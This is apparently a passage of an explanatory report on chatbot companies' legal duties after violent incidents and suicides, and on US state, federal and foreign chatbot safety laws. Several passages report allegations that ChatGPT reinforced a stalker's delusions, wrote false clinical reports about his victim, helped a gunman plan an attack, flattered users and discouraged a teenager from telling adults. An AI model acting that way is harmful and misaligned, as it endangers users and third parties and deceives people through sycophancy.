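A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's position is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, unless it turns out that staff had reviewed the gunman's account before the attack.

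A stalking case has the facts closest to those of *Tarasoff*. An anonymous woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and wrote false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. He sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. According to her complaint, OpenAI's software flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. A member of the safety team reviewed it the next day and restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

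Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended the alleged stalker's account on 8 April, the day the company says it first learned of the situation. The woman who made the allegations says she had already sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. On 13 April a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers the chat logs. Because this was an emergency order, the judge did not decide whether her allegations are true or whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

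If her allegations are accurate, the victim was identifiable and a human reviewer at OpenAI had seen the danger signs. She would have learned little from a warning, since she already knew that he was stalking her. She needed OpenAI to keep his account closed and perhaps to tell the police, and *Tarasoff*'s broader duty to protect could cover both steps.

### How far a company resembles a therapist

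A chatbot company can have more information about a user's plans than a therapist does, because it has every message word for word and people tell chatbots things they hide from professionals. But a company can store a message without understanding it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account, so a court could find a duty there without requiring companies to read everyone's conversations.

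Companies can close an account, change how the chatbot replies and call the police, but a banned user can switch to another company's chatbot. OpenAI says that the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company cannot start the process of committing someone to hospital.

If the plaintiffs can show that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, they may not need *Tarasoff*, because they could rely on the ordinary duty not to endanger others. The comparison with therapists matters most if the chatbot's responses were appropriate but the company warned no one.

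The biggest legal obstacle to a duty to warn is that the duty in *Tarasoff* came from the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist agrees to treat someone, meets them repeatedly and has training in assessing violence. An OpenAI reviewer reads text from a stranger, and no profession has settled what a competent reviewer should notice. California's Supreme Court has recognised other special relationships, ruling in 2018 that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But a university has a relationship with the student who gets hurt, while OpenAI had no relationship with the children in Tumbler Ridge.

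Chatbot companies are more likely than therapists to make mistakes because of their scale. A therapist might see 30 patients a week, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users. Most flags for a rare danger are false alarms. For example, some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of stabbing a relative, which horrify them and which they don't want to act on. A therapist would usually recognise this, but a reviewer with a few pages of text might call the police.

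OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is just over two a day, which the company and the police can manage. A legal duty to warn could raise the number sharply if companies faced lawsuits for missed threats but not for needless reports. With 800 million weekly users, reporting one in a million each week would produce about 10,400 reports a quarter.

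The last objection is that people stop confiding in someone who might report them. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that a duty to warn would keep dangerous patients out of treatment and lead to more violence. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5 per cent. That seems too large, since few killers tell a therapist their plans, and other changes in those states could explain some of the increase. Still, a duty to warn may not save lives overall.

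Confidentiality is a weaker objection for a chatbot company than for a therapist, because users don't have the same legal privilege. OpenAI has argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what online services may disclose, required the court to seal the Tumbler Ridge conversations. Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the act does apply, it permits but does not require services to tell US authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

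On balance, the strongest case is for a narrow duty that would apply once a trained reviewer has found a serious threat against an identifiable person or place. The company could meet it by telling the police and, where possible, the potential victim. The stalking case might qualify if the woman's allegations are true. Tumbler Ridge might qualify only if the shooter's conversations pointed to the school or to family members.

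### Whether choosing to monitor creates a duty

British Columbia also argues that OpenAI took on a duty when it set up a system to detect threats and refer them to police. US law recognises this kind of claim, called negligent undertaking. Someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, but generally only if the carelessness increased the danger, if they took over a duty somebody else owed, or if people relied on their help.

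Reliance looks hard to prove here. The police would have to show that they did less because they expected OpenAI to call, and there is no public sign of that. OpenAI described its referral system in an August 2025 post, two months after it decided not to report the account, and wrote only that it "may" refer cases to the police. The province's better argument is that OpenAI increased the danger by failing to keep a banned user out, though she might have used another chatbot instead.

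Treating monitoring as the source of the duty would also let a company reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. US law on child sexual abuse material avoids some of this problem. Online services must report any they find but don't have to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Reporting threats on that scale would be much harder, because software can match known images but can only estimate whether someone will carry out a threat.

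### OpenAI's new threshold and Canada's response

In August 2025 OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to police if reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter of February 2026 describes a more flexible test, under which a user need not have discussed the target, method and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said "we notify" instead of "may refer", though the risk still had to be imminent and credible.

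O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago", which would put the change before the shooting. Global News asked the company for the exact date. The date matters because OpenAI says it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. If those criteria were in force by the autumn, staff who reviewed old bans could have alerted the police months before the attack.

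Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review messages it had flagged over the previous year in that way. According to Solomon, Altman said this was already under way, The Logic reports. Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new rules. OpenAI promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects banned users who return, and periodically check its software's thresholds.

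Ministers left a first meeting with OpenAI disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that voluntary promises like these need the backing of enforceable legal obligations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and The Canadian Press (2026) reports that the company is contesting the order.

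In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary suspension. These measures may interrupt someone's planning, but they may also send that person to a service that nobody monitors. OpenAI has promised its first public report on how it handles such cases for early 2027. It has not published how many of the 200 referrals led police to a real danger, which outsiders would need to know to judge the new threshold.

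## Statutes and regulators

While courts decide whether chatbot companies owe users a duty of care, some US states have written specific duties into law. By July 2026, twelve states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The best-known laws deal with suicide and with children, and do little for an adult who is becoming deluded.

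### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition is broader than the everyday one because it depends on what the system can do, not how the company markets it. ChatGPT probably qualifies, since it can remember users and many people talk to it for company.

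The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. An assistant that edits spreadsheets but will also discuss a divorce would seem to fall outside this exemption. Most smart speakers are exempt, as are video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. These rules protect adults as well as minors, but they leave most of the protocol's design to the company. They don't require human review, an alert to a relative or a test of whether the protocol still works after 500 messages, and the law doesn't mention delusions or mania.

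A company must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Three further duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user plainly that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

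From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The law leaves other claims intact, so a family could add this claim to a suit for negligence or design defect. The family would still have to prove that the violation caused the injury.

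### What the California laws would have changed for Adam Raine

Adam Raine died six months before Newsom signed SB 243. Had the law been in force, its main requirement, that chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services, might have made little difference, because OpenAI says ChatGPT had already directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The duty to prevent suicide content is more relevant to his parents' allegations about suicide methods. But the law requires a company to maintain a protocol, and OpenAI could argue that it had one, even if it sometimes failed. SB 243 would not have required anyone to tell his parents.

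California passed a stricter law in September 2026 and named it after him. Adam's Law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies to establish users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. By default, users under 18 may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The law also restricts chatbot memory, with looser rules for users aged 16 and 17.

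Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, claiming to be conscious, giving excessive praise or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Chatbots must also not discourage a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, as Adam's parents allege ChatGPT did.

The text requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. A company can therefore choose the crisis line without telling the parents, although CalMatters reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

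Under a separate rule, a company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Adam's parents say he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, so this rule might have led OpenAI to contact them while he was alive. Whether the rule applies could depend on whether a company "knows" something that only its software has detected.

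Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's three protections for known minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement protections start on 1 July 2027. Unless another provision delays the deletion, minors could have fewer protections for the six months in between.

### New York and Illinois

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* says operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and promptly direct users to crisis services. They must also remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI, according to the Hudson Valley Post.

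Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, covering minors, on 28 October 2026. It bans 12 categories of "unsafe" features for under-18s and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. The bans cover personal opinions, "flattery or sycophancy", and suggestions that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. LaCasse adds that companies must offer at least one way to prove age without a government ID and delete the age data afterwards.

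In August 2025, Illinois restricted who may provide therapy. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public, and licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work but may not let it treat patients or make treatment decisions on its own. The law applies to products offered as therapy, so it gives little protection to people who use ChatGPT as a therapist.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement | Start date |
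|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs; users of all ages | Suicide protocol, disclosure that it is AI, extra rules for known minors | Injured people can sue | 1 January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | The same chatbots; under-18s | Risk assessments, audits, time limits, limits on memory and flattery | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents can sue | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
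| New York, companion law | Chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship; users of all ages | Crisis referrals, reminders every three hours | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
| New York, law on minors | Most generative chatbots; under-18s and users of unknown age | Twelve categories of banned features, age checks | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
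| Illinois, therapy law | Anyone who provides or offers therapy | No therapy by AI; limits on therapists' use of it | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |

Hawaii also passed an Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act in 2026. In California, a law Newsom signed alongside Adam's Law puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

The newest rules may indirectly benefit adults. An adult in New York who skips the age check should get a chatbot that doesn't flatter them, but the company can give the ordinary version to adults who prove their age.

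### Congress

Congress has debated several chatbot bills, but none appears to have become law as of early December 2026. The GUARD Act, led by Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that parents urged senators to pass strict safeguards shortly before a committee was due to consider the bill in April.

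Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz prefer to give parents control. Their CHATBOT Act would make companies build "family accounts", according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). Like alerts to parents, family accounts could endanger a teenager with a violent parent.

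The House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package omits a duty of care that senators consider essential. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

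The two chambers have little time to agree, because any bill that has not passed both before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The federal government could also override state laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass several online safety measures, including federal age checks. If the federal law were weak, users could have less protection than they have now. President Trump had already signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and this one directed officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety.

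### Federal regulators

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, especially for children. The seven were Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though it can use what it learns to open cases against individual companies. These studies can take years. The FTC began one on social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

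The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat a disease. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, and at that point the agency had not authorised any.

The FDA's authority depends largely on what a company says its product is for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression must meet the agency's requirements, while a general assistant that gives the same advice to the same patient usually doesn't have to. Because claiming a medical benefit brings much stricter rules, this could discourage companies from running clinical trials of whether their chatbots help. Adam's Law closes part of this gap for children in California by requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA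 regulates it as a device.

### State attorneys general

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). The suit alleges, among other things, that the Florida State University gunman sought advice from ChatGPT before the shooting. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but a criminal case would require a much higher standard of proof.

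Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and wants rules that apply to the whole industry.

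These suits rely on consumer protection law, so a state generally has to prove that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, but not that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases. Tests of what ChatGPT writes to simulated users could therefore be strong evidence for the states, especially if OpenAI was advertising the product as safe at the time.

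The states have already used this kind of law against social media companies. CalMatters reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion and change its products to settle claims that it had knowingly harmed teenagers' mental health. Levy (2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. A settlement of that size could change chatbots faster than individual trials, but it would leave the disputed facts undecided.

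### Other countries

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability in ways that distort a person's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A serious psychotic illness could count as a disability, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited it, which may be difficult if the chatbot flatters everyone.

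In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content or search the web, so a chatbot that only holds private one-to-one conversations may fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

Australia has more specific rules. Since March 2026, industry codes enforced by its online safety regulator have required companion chatbot services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm or suicide.

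The most interventionist rules are in a draft that China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025. If a user mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users would also get a reminder after two hours to take a break. Companies would need a very large staff just to handle the false alarms.

### Definitions and the companies' influence on them

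A law that defines chatbots narrowly can exempt the products most people use. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get rules written to exempt some of their key products. A law that covered only chatbots marketed as companions would not cover ChatGPT, which is involved in most of the documented cases.

SB 243 avoids this problem better than its critics sometimes suggest, because it covers any chatbot capable of meeting social needs. Its weakness is that companies may be unsure which general-purpose products it covers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns. Before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that its definition might cover ordinary virtual assistants on websites.

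New York's law on minors is clearer. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" and exempts customer service and technical bots only if they can't discuss anything else. ChatGPT would be very unlikely to qualify for that exemption. The Business Council of New York State argued that such a broad definition would effectively ban minors from essential tools, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. But companies can keep serving minors if they remove the banned features.

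Companies can also narrow a law by changing what they must know about a user before its rules apply. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that Hawaii's bill applied some rules only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, while Arizona's applied them only to account holders. Safety advocates object that a company could ignore strong signs that someone without an account is 14. Requiring companies to check everyone's age would fix this but reduce adults' privacy.

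California's experience suggests that lobbying has weakened some laws. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 243, amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and some video games, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, blamed industry pressure and called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Governor Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that year, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have barred children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, and Newsom feared it would amount to a total ban for minors.

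A year later, Adam's Law brought back the audits, with OpenAI's support. Companies often know best which safeguards they can build, so their support doesn't prove that a law is weak, but it can still be self-interested. OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a teen version of ChatGPT before the law passed, so complying will probably cost it less than it would cost a small competitor.

### A patchwork of state rules

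The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. Ambrose warns that the resulting patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance without protecting children. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's chatbot bill on minors, partly because the state had not yet had time to measure the effects of its first law on companion chatbots.

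California and New York may treat the same chatbot reply differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a 12-year-old who has solved a difficult equation, "That's brilliant, you're a natural." California only requires companies to take reasonable measures against praise that is disproportionate to the context, so the reply is probably fine there, but in New York it might count as flattery. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

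The older laws in California and New York overlap heavily, so one crisis protocol could probably satisfy both. A company can also apply the strictest rule everywhere, as some carmakers do with emissions. Differences between state laws could also help researchers, who could compare states with and without a rule, provided that companies treat users differently in each.

### Counting referrals instead of results

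The most serious flaw in SB 243 is that it requires companies to count crisis referrals but not to show whether those referrals made anyone safer. In the earlier invented example of a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, a classifier flagged 2,199 people with a strict threshold and 51,410 with a loose one. If every flag led to one referral, switching to the loose threshold would multiply the company's count by about 23 but reach only 285 more people at risk. A regulator who saw only the count could not tell whether the company had become more careful, gained more users or started showing helplines to people who were joking.

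Companies could report better measures, such as how often users contact a helpline after a referral, how quickly staff review serious cases, and how their chatbots perform in long test conversations written by outsiders. The number of deaths would be a poor measure, because some users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does, and most companies would never hear about the deaths.

Defenders of SB 243 can argue that a basic protocol is better than none, and that legislators could not sensibly set targets before anyone knew what was achievable. Adam's Law goes further, with independent audits and risk assessments before each major release. However, a compliance audit can confirm that a company followed its policy without showing that the policy works. The audit reports are also confidential, so the public must rely on a yearly summary from the attorney general, starting in 2028.

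### Challenges based on free speech

Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, and the chatbot laws may face the same objection. Rules that require a helpline number or a statement that the user is talking to AI should be fairly easy to defend, because they add a short factual message. Laws that ban particular kinds of speech are more vulnerable to challenge. New York's ban on personal opinions, for example, might stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old which of two essay openings it prefers.

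States can argue that children need more protection than adults. The Supreme Court accepted that argument for pornography in 2025, but in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Chatbot flattery is closer to violent video games than to pornography, since there is no tradition of outlawing it. A state would have a stronger case if it banned only flattery that research links to harm, such as telling a user who has stopped sleeping that he has a divine mission.

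Requirements to assess risk may also be open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on the part of an earlier California law that required companies to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Under Adam's Law, companies assess the effects of their own chatbots, which looks more like product testing. That distinction would probably persuade a judge who regards a chatbot as a product, but it might not persuade one who regards its replies as protected speech.
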